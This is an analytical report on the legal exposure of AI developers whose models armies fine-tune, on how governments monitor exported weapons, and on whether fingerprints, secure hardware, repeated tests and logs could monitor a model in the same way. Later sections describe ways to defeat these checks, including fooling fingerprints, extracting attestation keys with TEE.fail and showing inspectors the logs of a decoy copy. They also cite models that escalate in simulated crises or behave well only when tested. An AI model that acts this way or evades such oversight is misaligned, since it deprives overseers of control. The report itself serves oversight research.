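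French courts can try companies as well as people. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism because it had paid armed groups, including ISIS, to keep a factory running in Syria. *The Lafarge case* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) reports that everyone convicted has appealed. A separate investigation of Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity is still open. France's highest criminal court ruled earlier in the same affair that a company can be complicit without sharing the killers' aims.

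The French case closest to AI concerns Amesys, a company accused of selling internet surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. In November 2022, a Paris appeal court upheld the company's indictment for complicity in torture, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*. The indictment shows that judges will treat software as a possible means of committing such a crime, although it is not a conviction.

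### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They don't legally bind companies, but many have promised to follow them. They apply to harm that a criminal court would never consider, and what a company should do under them depends on how it is involved in the harm.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
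|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | A developer unlawfully hands its users' private messages to an army | Stop, and provide a remedy to those harmed |
| Contributing to harm | Its engineers tune a model to pick people out for detention, although the ministry is known to torture detainees | Stop contributing, press the ministry to change, and help to provide a remedy |
| Being directly linked to harm | A ministry uses an ordinary translation model during abuses that the developer did nothing to encourage | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

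The principles call this influence leverage, and a developer has far more of it over a paying customer than over a ministry that downloaded the weights. A company without enough leverage should try to gain more, for instance by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would itself hurt people.

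A company can move from one row to another. John Ruggie, the Harvard scholar who drafted the principles, described contribution and linkage as points on a continuum. A developer that was at first only linked to an army's abuses may come to contribute to them if it learns that the army is using its model to commit them and does nothing for a year.

Under the principles, in armed conflict companies should respect the law of war as well as human rights. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal risk, wherever they operate. A 2022 guide from the UN Development Programme and the UN's working group on business and human rights calls for "heightened" diligence, which means studying the conflict as well as the product. For a tuning contract, that would include checking things that a test for harmful answers doesn't cover: which units will use the model, where they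 are fighting, what investigators have reported about them, and how the company would withdraw.

Some national laws turn parts of these standards into legal duties. France's 2017 law on the duty of vigilance requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses. It covers only companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, so it leaves out most AI developers.

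### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, adds few obligations for developers with military customers. It excludes AI systems that a company supplies, or a customer uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "with or without modification" and covers private contractors as well as armies. If a police force later uses the same system, the Act applies to that use.

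The exclusion refers to AI systems, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. A developer that offers such a model on the European market therefore still has duties under the Act, even if an army is one of its users. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they pose systemic risks. A model that a developer builds for an army and never offers to anyone else probably falls outside the Act, though the wording leaves some doubt.

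Whoever modifies a model usually has fewer duties than its original developer. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Military tuning would almost never come close to that threshold. If each of the 100,000 records behind ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, was 500 tokens long and the researchers trained on each three times, they used 150 million tokens. Meta trained the original model on a trillion or more. Computing is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the tuning would have used about 0.015% of the original amount.

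A contractor that tunes a general model for an army therefore usually has no duties under the Act for that work. The original developer's documents could still help the army's lawyers with a weapons review, but they describe the model before tuning.

### Four cases

If a developer publishes general-purpose weights and an army it has never dealt with uses them in a war crime, the developer is very unlikely to be complicit. Legal systems broadly agree that an accomplice must know at least the essentials of the crime. Learning that an army has downloaded the model, as Meta did with ChatBIT, does not amount to knowing of a crime. That could change if the developer knew that a particular force was using each release in atrocities and published improvements that suited that force. No court has decided such a case, so a prosecutor would have to argue from cases about chemicals and weapons.

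Under the Guiding Principles, a developer should consider foreseeable military abuse before it publishes the weights, because it will have almost no leverage afterwards. It is less clear whether the developer has a "business relationship" with an anonymous downloader. The principles define the term broadly enough to include a state body linked to a company's products, but they were written with customers and suppliers in mind.

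**A paid tuning contract.** Helping an army fight lawfully isn't complicity, even when people die, because a lawful attack is not a crime. But a contract makes it easier to prove what the developer knew. The developer's engineers see the training examples, discuss the purpose and adapt the model to it, much as the plaintiffs said Cisco did. If those examples are photographs of protesters labelled for arrest, the company can't plausibly say it supplied a neutral tool. Under settled law in countries such as the Netherlands, a supplier can be guilty without sharing the customer's aims. The claim that a tuned model can be a means of committing a crime, as a shipment of chemicals can, still rests on an analogy, though a fairly strong one.

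A developer is most exposed when it keeps updating a model after credible reports of abuse. Van Anraat kept selling when many other suppliers had pulled out, and the Dutch appeal court held that against him. Reports from UN investigators or the company's own staff make it hard to claim ignorance later, which is partly why campaigners now write to companies. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (2025) alleged that Microsoft's services to the Israeli military made it complicit in atrocities in Gaza. No court has made such a finding, and a letter doesn't prove its claims, but a company that receives one should investigate and keep a record of what it finds.

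The content of an update also matters. An update that helps the model find targets faster could make further crimes easier. One that stops it from mistaking ambulances for trucks could save lives, although it might also keep the system in use for longer. A criminal court would ask whether the update helped the military commit the crimes and what the company knew when it sent the update. Under the Guiding Principles, the developer could offer the safety fix while refusing new features until the ministry allowed an inquiry.

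Ending a contract with a military stops the developer's future contribution, but it doesn't erase liability for earlier help. A developer that contributed to harm should still help provide a remedy. Leaving abruptly can also hurt people, for instance if medics use the same model to translate for wounded civilians, so it may be better to end targeting work at once and other services over several weeks. Before closing the account, the developer should preserve its logs, the training examples it holds and the tuned model, because investigators may have no other way to establish what the army did with the model.

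## How do governments monitor the weapons they export?

A government that approves an arms export relies on the buyer's promises about how it will use and protect the weapons. Some governments check afterwards whether the buyer kept those promises. The United States probably has the most extensive system, which consists mainly of counting the weapons it has exported. American officials can often establish whether a missile is still in the buyer's stockpile, but if it has been fired, they seldom investigate the target.

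### What American law requires

In 1996 Congress added section 40A to the Arms Export Control Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*. The section requires the president to run a programme of end-use monitoring. "To the extent practicable", the programme must provide "reasonable assurance" that buyers obey American conditions on use, transfer and security, and that they use the weapons for the purposes for which they received them. It must also prevent buyers from extracting the technology, for instance by reverse engineering.

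Section 40A requires only reasonable assurance, which is much less than proof. It sets no inspection schedule or minimum share of the weapons that officials must find, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" lets them skip checks that a war makes too dangerous. The Pentagon sets the detailed deadlines in its own manual, so it can miss many of them and still argue that it has complied with the Act. But the standard covers how weapons are used as well as where they are, so counting them can satisfy only part of it.

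The United States monitors the weapons it exports mainly through two programmes. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell abroad under licence. According to a textbook from the Defense Security Cooperation University, which trains the officials involved, a buyer must promise not to pass a weapon to anyone else without American consent, not to use it for unauthorised purposes, and to protect it about as well as the United States would. The buyer must also let American officials verify that it keeps these promises.

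### One sale, from request to disposal

Suppose Poland asks the US government for 100 Javelin anti-tank missiles. The Pentagon has applied its stricter level of monitoring to Javelins because a soldier can carry one and a terrorist group would want one.

**Before the sale.** American military staff at the embassy send Poland's request for missiles to the agencies concerned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. Officials must decide which technology they can release before they make an offer or, for a large sale, notify Congress. The offer contains the promises Poland must accept and special conditions on storage. The Pentagon's rules, in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, forbid delivering such missiles to a site that the American military has not certified.

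Before shipping the missiles to Poland, the US Army sends their serial numbers to a Pentagon database. Poland normally becomes the legal owner when the missiles leave the American depot. US embassy staff must visit within 90 days of delivery to check every serial number. After that, they must see every missile and inspect the store's security at least once a year. Checks on missiles that are away with troops can wait until 90 days after the missiles return. If staff find a fault, they ask Poland to report within 60 days on how it is fixing the problem.

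Poland must report any missile it fires, in training or in combat. If one disappears, embassy staff must tell Washington at once and get a written account from Poland within 30 days. The annual count is a safeguard in case Poland doesn't notice a loss or doesn't report it. If a theft is equally likely on any day of the year, the count will reveal it about six months later on average.

**Retransfer.** If Poland wants to give some of the missiles to another country, it needs the State Department's written consent. The request form has 15 parts, including what the missiles originally cost, why Poland no longer wants them and what the new owner plans to do with them. The new owner's foreign ministry usually has to sign the same promises Poland made, which the Pentagon's manual calls "generally non-negotiable". Congress gets 30 days to block the transfer if the major equipment being transferred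 originally cost at least $14 million, or $25 million when the recipient belongs to NATO or is one of five other close partners.

Poland also needs permission to scrap the missiles, or even to put one in a museum. American officials must watch the destruction in person.

If officials suspect that Poland has broken a promise, they report it to the State Department, which investigates and decides what to do. The president must report violations to Congress. The United States can cancel an unfinished sale when the national interest requires it, and the State Department can revoke a company's export licence without notice. Both powers apply only to future deliveries, so they cannot recover missiles that Poland already owns.

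### Routine and enhanced monitoring

Most American weapons get much lighter treatment than Javelins.

| | Routine monitoring | Enhanced monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Typical items | Tanks, combat aircraft, warships, artillery, most bombs | Stinger and Javelin missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles, portable night-vision devices |
| Storage | Usually no special conditions | The American military certifies the site before delivery |
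| Checks | At least one observation in each country every three months, often during a visit made for another reason | Every item by serial number within 90 days of delivery, then every year |
| Acceptable evidence | What staff see themselves, what embassy colleagues tell them, credible local news reports | Inspection by an American official, unless the Pentagon lets the buyer report for itself in a war zone |
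| Disposal | Officials may watch or accept documents | Officials must watch |

The enhanced items in the table come from the 2024 version of the Pentagon's list. The current version is on a website that only Pentagon cardholders can open, so outsiders can no longer check which weapons are on the list.

Officials may check a fighter jet and its bombs only occasionally, but they count a soldier's night-vision goggles every year. This difference reflects the Pentagon's concerns. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) tells officials to consider three dangers: that an enemy will learn the secrets of an advanced weapon, that it will break into secure communications, or that terrorists will get a small, deadly weapon. All three concern a weapon reaching the wrong hands, rather than the chance that the buyer itself will bomb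 a hospital.

In a few cases, the manual does cover how buyers use weapons. It instructs embassy staff to stay informed about how a buyer uses cluster munitions and white phosphorus, which carry extra restrictions. Staff must also report any sign of misuse they learn of, whatever the source.

### Blue Lantern and commercial sales

If Poland bought its weapons directly from an American company, the State Department would be responsible for the checks. Separate State Department offices decide on licences, run the Blue Lantern checks and enforce the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Officials can check a buyer before they grant the licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. They mainly aim to confirm that the buyer is genuine and that the goods reached the destination named in the licence.

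The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* that nearly a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 by Blue Lantern, the State Department's monitoring program, ended unfavourably. That share isn't a measure of how often American arms exports are diverted, because the department concentrates on sales that already look risky, and a case can end unfavourably over mismatched paperwork without any sign that the buyer diverted the weapons.

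### Overdue inventories in Ukraine and Israel

Annual missile counts are manageable in a Polish warehouse but were harder in Ukraine, where the war restricted American officials' movements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2, 2023, the United States and its partners had given Ukraine about $1.699 billion worth of items that needed enhanced monitoring. Inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion worth, or 59%.

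The Pentagon had too few staff where the weapons arrived, and it had no procedure for enhanced monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, ten months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its database was also inaccurate. Monitoring was improving, and the share of overdue items had fallen by 27 percentage points since February 2023.

A missile that is overdue to be counted is not necessarily missing. The inspector general did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted weapons, and Defense One (2024) reported that the office had found no systematic diversion of key weapons. But the count is supposed to reveal diversion, so if officials haven't checked most of the stock, finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that nothing was diverted.

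The new procedure let Ukrainian officials make their own reports on the weapons. Under the Pentagon's current rules, a buyer in a war zone can submit barcode scans, inventories or signed receipts, after agreeing on a plan for each type of item. This is a sensible way to avoid sending inspectors to the front, but the evidence comes from the government being monitored. *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Pentagon had not assessed whether its modified approach guarded well enough against loss or misuse.

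American-made equipment donated by other countries was even harder to track. By April 2024 the State Department had approved 217 retransfers to Ukraine from more than 26 donors, according to a second GAO report that August. Pentagon officials responsible for monitoring the equipment often learned of a transfer only when it reached the border, if at all. Donors had to ask permission, but neither department verified that the approved items had arrived, so the resulting records showed what donors were allowed to send rather than what Ukraine received.

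Items under enhanced monitoring are also a small part of American military aid to Ukraine. That aid had passed $40 billion by March 2024, and the $1.699 billion under enhanced monitoring the previous summer was equivalent to about 4% of it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine Since 2022* (2026) puts American commitments at more than $68.2 billion by June 2026. Most of the shells and vehicles bought with this money would have received routine monitoring at best.

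The inspector general has since found similar problems in Israel. By November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items there that needed enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News' *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). The headline is misleading because $13.4 billion was the value of all the aid, and the auditors found that the Pentagon had improperly tracked significant parts of it, not all of it. They blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Israel is much smaller than Ukraine and has long experience with American weapons, so the buyer's inexperience can't fully explain the problems.

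### Yemen, Gaza and the question of use

Even a perfect inventory would reveal little about how an army fights. Ukraine's documents reporting on a missile must give its description, its serial number, the date and whether it is active, expended, destroyed or lost. A missile that has hit something is listed as "expended", and the required details don't include its target.

The war in Yemen exposed this gap. GAO reported in June 2022 that the Pentagon had administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2015 and 2021. Over roughly the same period, UN-appointed experts attributed more than 18,000 civilian deaths and injuries to air strikes by the coalition the two countries led. Yet the Pentagon had not reported any incident of possible unauthorised use of American equipment, and the State Department could not show GAO that it had investigated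 any.

The best evidence about particular strikes came from outside the monitoring system. In August 2018 a coalition aircraft bombed a school bus in northern Yemen and killed dozens of boys. CNN and weapons experts identified the bomb as American from markings on fragments photographed at the scene. An inspector in a Saudi warehouse could at most have noticed that a bomb was missing. Investigators would have needed to know what the pilot and his commanders believed they were attacking to judge whether the attack was lawful, and only Saudi Arabia could tell them that.

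The United States has sometimes acted on how recipients used its weapons. The Reagan administration stopped supplying cluster munitions to Israel in 1982 after Israel used them in populated areas of Lebanon, and the ban lasted six years. In February 2024 President Biden began requiring countries that received American weapons to promise in writing to follow the law of war. That May his administration told Congress it was reasonable to assess that Israel had used American weapons in Gaza in ways inconsistent with that law. But it said it lacked the information to confirm this for specific strikes, and it still accepted Israel's promises as credible. President Trump withdrew the requirement in 2025.

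Officials lacked facts in Gaza, but politics also mattered. Investigating whether an ally misused American weapons is much more politically sensitive than counting missiles in a warehouse, because a finding of misuse would force the US government either to punish the ally or to explain why it won't. The Defense Security Cooperation University's textbook calls visits to investigate suspected violations "extremely rare", partly because of this sensitivity.

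### German and Swiss checks

In 2015 Germany introduced checks on exported weapons after delivery, and it carried out the first in India in 2017. The checks apply mainly to small arms sold to governments outside the European Union and NATO. The buyer agrees in advance to admit German officials, who compare the serial numbers on the guns with those on the export papers. Germany makes only a few visits a year and sends officials from home to do them, whereas the United States has military staff permanently based at its embassies.

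Switzerland inspects a wider range of weapons. It tightened its rules after a journalist found Swiss hand grenades in Syria in 2012. The Swiss government traced them to a delivery to the United Arab Emirates, which had given some to Jordan years earlier despite promising not to pass them on. Buyers outside a group of trusted states may now have to accept Swiss inspectors as a condition of the sale. Like the Germans, the Swiss mainly check that the buyer still has what it bought.

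Requiring buyers to get the exporter's consent before they transfer weapons to others can be effective when they intend to keep their word. In 2022 Germany wanted to give Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles, which Ukraine was using against Russian drones. Switzerland refused because its law barred arms exports to countries at war and it regarded equal treatment of Russia and Ukraine as part of its neutrality. It also refused requests from Denmark to send armoured vehicles and from Spain to send anti-aircraft guns.

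Germany could physically have shipped the ammunition, but it obeyed because it had signed an agreement and wanted to keep buying from Switzerland and other countries that might ask for similar promises. After the refusals, the German arms maker Rheinmetall set up a production line for Gepard ammunition in Germany and began deliveries to Ukraine in 2023, which made the Swiss veto matter much less. The case also shows that a seller's conditions may have little to do with preventing abuse, since few of Ukraine's supporters thought shooting down drones was a misuse of the ammunition.

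### Changes under the 2026 arms transfer strategy

American companies make a similar complaint about their own government. Kausner (2026), in *Regulatory Friendly Fire*, argues that allies "chafe at the re-transfer restrictions" and avoid American parts because one controlled component can bring a whole foreign-made system under American rules. Buyers then turn to competitors that set fewer conditions. Kausner is a senior executive at Anduril, which wants to sell more weapons abroad, but he was once deputy director of the agency that runs Golden Sentry. His argument is strongest for close allies and equipment that other countries also make, and weaker for a buyer with a record of bombing civilians, since a seller may be right to give up that business.

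In February 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026). It told officials to write clear criteria for enhanced monitoring within 90 days, to plan a lighter version of the "onerous" retransfer process, and to set up a group to coordinate monitoring by the Pentagon and the State and Commerce departments. The order says that better coordination should reduce the risk of diversion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) put more emphasis on cutting delays and bureaucracy.

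The Pentagon issued the new criteria in May. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must now sign any request from the military services to add a weapon to the enhanced list, and the services must review every year whether each item still belongs there. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency describes this as strengthening the programme. A shorter list could help, because a small staff might finish its counts on time. But the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* interprets the order as mostly implying less regulation. The new signature requirement also makes it harder to add a weapon. Because access to the list is now restricted, the public can't easily tell whether it is shrinking.

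The Pentagon has also moved the agency that runs Golden Sentry from under its policy chief to under the official in charge of buying weapons, ExecutiveGov reports. The move is meant to speed up sales. It could also make the agency more reluctant to upset a customer, though the agency has always both promoted and monitored arms sales.

### Limits built into the weapon

Governments can also rely on the weapon's design, which works even when nobody is inspecting it. The simplest method is to sell a weaker version. For example, the United States usually exports its Abrams tank without the secret depleted-uranium armour used on American tanks, so nobody can recover that armour from a tank the buyer loses or resells.

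The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2022 that the Pentagon had secretly altered the 20 HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launchers it had sent to Ukraine so that they couldn't fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to about 300 kilometres. The Biden administration feared that Ukraine would strike deep inside Russia and widen the war. Officials told the newspaper that the changes affected both hardware and software and would have worked even if Ukraine had obtained the missiles from another country.

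The American alteration to Ukraine's launchers controlled use directly, which inspections rarely do, and it didn't depend on Ukraine's promises. But it was crude, because it blocked a class of missile whatever the target and left Ukraine free to aim its shorter-range rockets as it chose. The policy behind it soon changed. Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles in October 2023, so either the Americans had reversed the alteration or Ukraine used other launchers.

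Anti-tamper features protect the technology inside a weapon. Engineers may encrypt its software, seal its circuits so that opening them destroys them, or make a component erase its data if someone tampers with it. These features can delay a skilled opponent, but they don't stop the rightful owner from firing the weapon at the wrong target. The Pentagon now wants designers to plan for export from the start, according to the Department of War's *Unifying Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise* (2025), because adding protection to a finished weapon is slow and expensive.

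Many modern weapons also depend on the seller long after delivery. Countries that fly the American F-35 fighter need spare parts, software updates and data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. In March 2025, some European politicians feared that Washington could disable their F-35s remotely, and the Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch". Even without one, an air force that stops receiving parts and updates will gradually lose the use of its aircraft.

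Exported weapons can remain in use for a very long time after the supplier cuts off spare parts. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution and stopped supplying parts afterward. Iran stripped some aircraft to repair others, copied components and bought more through smugglers. It flew F-14s against Iraq throughout the 1980s and still had some in service four decades after the last American shipment.

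## Could a fine-tuned model be monitored like an exported weapon?

A developer could copy much of what the Pentagon does to monitor exported missiles, but it could not reliably count copies of a model, and counting is what arms monitoring does best. An inspector with access to a model's weights can usually tell which original it came from, even after heavy fine-tuning, but nobody can show that a ministry has no other copies. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the developer can control it more closely than any government controls a weapon it has delivered.

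| For an exported missile | For a model | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A fingerprint that links a tuned model to its original | Yes, if the inspector can open the weights |
| Certified storage | Encrypted weights that only approved hardware can unlock | Yes, but whoever owns the machine can defeat it |
| Inspection | Usage logs, and tests repeated after each fine-tuning | The tests do; complete logs depend on the ministry's honesty |
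| Consent to retransfer | Permission before a derivative model leaves the ministry | In contracts; the hardware can enforce it only while it stays secure |
| Withholding spare parts | Ending updates or access | Works at once on a hosted model, slowly or not at all on a delivered one |

### Fingerprints in place of serial numbers

The simplest way to identify a model is by its hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a hash can't link a fine-tuned model to its original. An inspector needs a fingerprint to do that, meaning a measurable property of the original that fine-tuning leaves largely intact.

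Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measure how a model processes text. They feed it 200 set passages. Each layer l of the model updates its internal state h, and they record the size of that update relative to the state:

ρ_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

They also record how ρ changes from layer to layer and how far the state has moved since the start. They compare these measurements for two models to get a score of up to 1, and treat 0.5 or more as evidence of common origin.

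The method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs of models in the main test. Another test compared Llama 2 with a model that other researchers had made by training it on 700 billion more tokens. The method gave the pair a score of 0.9995, while an older method that works directly from the weights gave it 0.016 and missed the relationship. Military fine-tuning normally uses far less data, so it is unlikely to hide a model's origin by accident.

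Deliberately hiding a model's origin also looks difficult. Tang and colleagues trained two models to escape detection. The scores collapsed on the passages used in that training but stayed above 0.5 on passages the team had kept secret. But the training lasted only 1,000 steps, and a ministry could try for months. The main test also included no model with more than 14 billion weights. False accusations are another danger, since three rival methods wrongly linked most of the unrelated pairs, and one linked all 672.

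Some fingerprints suit an isolated network because they need only the weight file, so the inspector doesn't have to run the model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for offline audits. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares more than 110 pairs of models by how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. A finer comparison in the same paper distinguished versions of one original by training method and by how much data the tuning used. An inspector could use this to check a ministry's account of its tuning, though it wouldn't reveal what the data contained.

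All these methods require access to the weights, and a ministry that is hiding a model won't provide it. Developers can instead put secret questions to a suspect model and look for telltale answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such schemes against a host trying to avoid detection. The host defeated eight of them every time, and the other two in 94% and 65% of attempts.

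A fingerprint of this kind also identifies the model but not the copy, so it is closer to the name of a missile type than to a serial number. To tell customers apart, a developer must train a different secret question and answer into each customer's copy. Researchers disagree about how well these marks last. In *DNF* (2026), one scheme's marks vanished after fine-tuning, while those of another, called IF, all survived. But in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), IF's marks disappeared from two small models after training on French conversations, and only 40% survived in a larger one. That paper's own marks all survived, as did most of those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026). Each team was testing its own method, so a developer should check whether a mark survives fine-tuning on the kind of data the customer will use.

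Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's output, fade faster. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that after 300 steps of training on mathematics, its detector recognised 43% of the model's texts at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of other texts. After 1,500 steps, it recognised 17%.

Tracing a leaked copy of a model doesn't recover it. In 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Nasery and colleagues recount that it was a proprietary model its developer, Mistral, had shared privately with early customers. By the time this was known, anyone could download it.

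### Encrypted weights on the ministry's own computers

Secure storage for a model could mean a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even its administrators can't read. The developer ships the weights encrypted. When the machine starts, its chips sign a report of the software they have loaded, a step called attestation. If the report matches what the developer approved, a key server releases the key to decrypt the weights inside the protected area. Nvidia's version protects the weights in the main processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). On an isolated network, the key server would have to be on site, or a courier would have to carry the reports out and the keys in. The ministry would also have to fine-tune the model inside the protected area.

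This protection fails against someone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device fitted between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks exploit the way current chips encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result every time. The TEE.fail device cost less than $1,000 to build. Its makers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, and could then run AI software outside the protected area while still passing Nvidia's checks. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that extracting these keys "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". A ministry that used the same attack could obtain the weights and keep sending the developer reports that showed nothing wrong.

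Intel (2025) responded that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. A proper fix would mean redesigning the encryption inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* says waiting for one is unrealistic as of 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers have accepted the weakness for the sake of speed, so customers must trust cloud companies to guard the machines. That arrangement makes sense when a cloud company hosts a model for a ministry, but if the ministry keeps the machine in its own building, the developer has to trust the ministry not to extract the weights.

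Older inspection methods could help. An attacker has to open the machine to install the device, so the developer could fit tamper-evident seals and have inspectors check them. Inspectors can also count sealed machines, which they can't do with copies of a file. But they would find a broken seal only after the attack, when the ministry may already have the weights.

### Repeating the tests after each fine-tuning

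A model may behave differently after every round of tuning, so a test result is valid only for the version tested. By contrast, an inspector who returns to a missile warehouse after a year expects to find the same missiles.

In a workable procedure, the developer would run an agreed set of tests on the original model before delivery. After each round of tuning, the ministry would record the new version's hash and someone would repeat the tests. The ministry would use only versions that passed, and inspectors could check a running model's hash against the hashes of those versions. Inspectors would need to include some new questions each time and keep them secret until the test, because otherwise the ministry could train the model to pass.

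The tests also have to be large enough to detect a change. If a model refuses 380 of 400 forbidden requests, or 95%, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011

The true rate is then probably between 93% and 97%. Inspectors would miss a one-point drop, but they would almost certainly notice one as large as the drop from about 95% to 57% that EdgeRunner measured after deliberately removing its model's refusals.

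Software inside the secure hardware could sign a statement about a model's properties, such as its test results, so a developer wouldn't have to take the ministry's word for them. PAL*M (2026) describes such a system for large models, but it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses an experiment in which five commercial models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A test with a few hundred questions could easily miss behaviour that rare. The paper concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make a catastrophic decision. A model might also behave well only when it detects a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military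 AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive while it is being examined.

A ministry could also get around logging by showing inspectors the logs of one copy and doing the work it wanted to hide on another. A cryptographic proof can confirm that a particular answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights, but such proofs are slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which proving a single run of a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds. At that speed, checking 100 randomly chosen answers a day would occupy an AI chip for more than 22 hours, and the inspector would still learn nothing about undeclared copies.

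### A worked example: one model, two sites and a contractor

Suppose a defence ministry receives a closed model with 70 billion parameters on an isolated network that connects two sites. It makes three derivative models to summarise intelligence reports, diagnose vehicle faults and answer logistics questions, respectively. It gives the vehicle model to a repair contractor. The computers at both sites lack secure hardware.

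The size of the file is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes:

70 billion × 16 / 8 = 140 GB

70 billion × 4 / 8 = 35 GB

If both sites hold the original and all three derivatives at 16 bits, the ministry has eight files totalling 1,120 GB, which would fit on one portable drive. At 4 bits, with some loss of quality, all four models take up 140 GB. Copying one 4-bit model to a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second would take 70 seconds.

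Once a year an inspector visits both sites, with permission to open the declared files and run tests.

| Question | What the inspector could establish |
|---|---|
| Does each site still have the original? | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Do the three derivatives come from it? | Very probably, from a fingerprint |
| Has a declared model changed since the last visit? | Yes, because its hash would differ |
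| Does it still refuse what the contract says it should? | Only as far as the tests can show |
| What data did the ministry tune it on? | Only what the ministry chooses to show |
| What has the ministry used it for? | Only what the ministry's logs record |
| Is there another copy, or a fourth derivative? | The inspector might find one, but could never rule it out |
| Has the contractor passed its model on? | Only if the contractor admits it or a copy turns up |

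The ministry could easily make a fourth derivative between visits. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so tuning on 100 million tokens would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or around four hours on eight modern AI chips. Four hours of heavy computing wouldn't stand out on a network that runs AI models every day.

The contractor's vehicle-diagnosis model probably retains most of the original's general ability, and the contractor could tune it again for other work. The developer's contract with the ministry can require consent for such a transfer, but the ministry could still hand over the file without it. With secure hardware, the contractor's machine would need its own key, so the developer would learn of the transfer before the model worked there. To avoid asking for a key, the ministry would have to break into the hardware, a much clearer violation than copying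 a file.

If the vehicle model later appeared on a public website, a fingerprint would show that it came from the developer's original. A separate mark in the contractor's copy might show who leaked it. Knowing the source would help the developer decide whether to trust the ministry with its next model.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The most serious difference is that a model can be copied. If Poland gives away a missile, its annual count will be one short, but a ministry that gives away a model still has it, so a count would find nothing missing. An official can also verify a missile's disposal by watching its destruction, but watching someone delete a model file doesn't rule out other copies.

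Models also differ from weapons because buyers routinely alter them. Rebuilding a missile's guidance system is unusual, and a contract can forbid it. But a ministry buys a model in order to fine-tune it, so each inspection may involve a version that nobody outside the ministry has seen before.

An inspector would learn most about the purpose of the changes from the tuning data, but the ministry most wants to hide that data. Labelled drone pictures reveal what an army's sensors can detect, and intercepted messages reveal whose communications it intercepts. A ministry may let foreign officials read serial numbers in a warehouse and still have good reason to keep this data from them.

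### Why a hosted model allows more control

A fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with a hosted model, which the provider can monitor, reconfigure, limit or withdraw at any time. The provider can also return to an earlier version if a newly tuned one behaves badly. If the contract allows, it can record every request, which is comparable to an arms inspector knowing the target of every missile.

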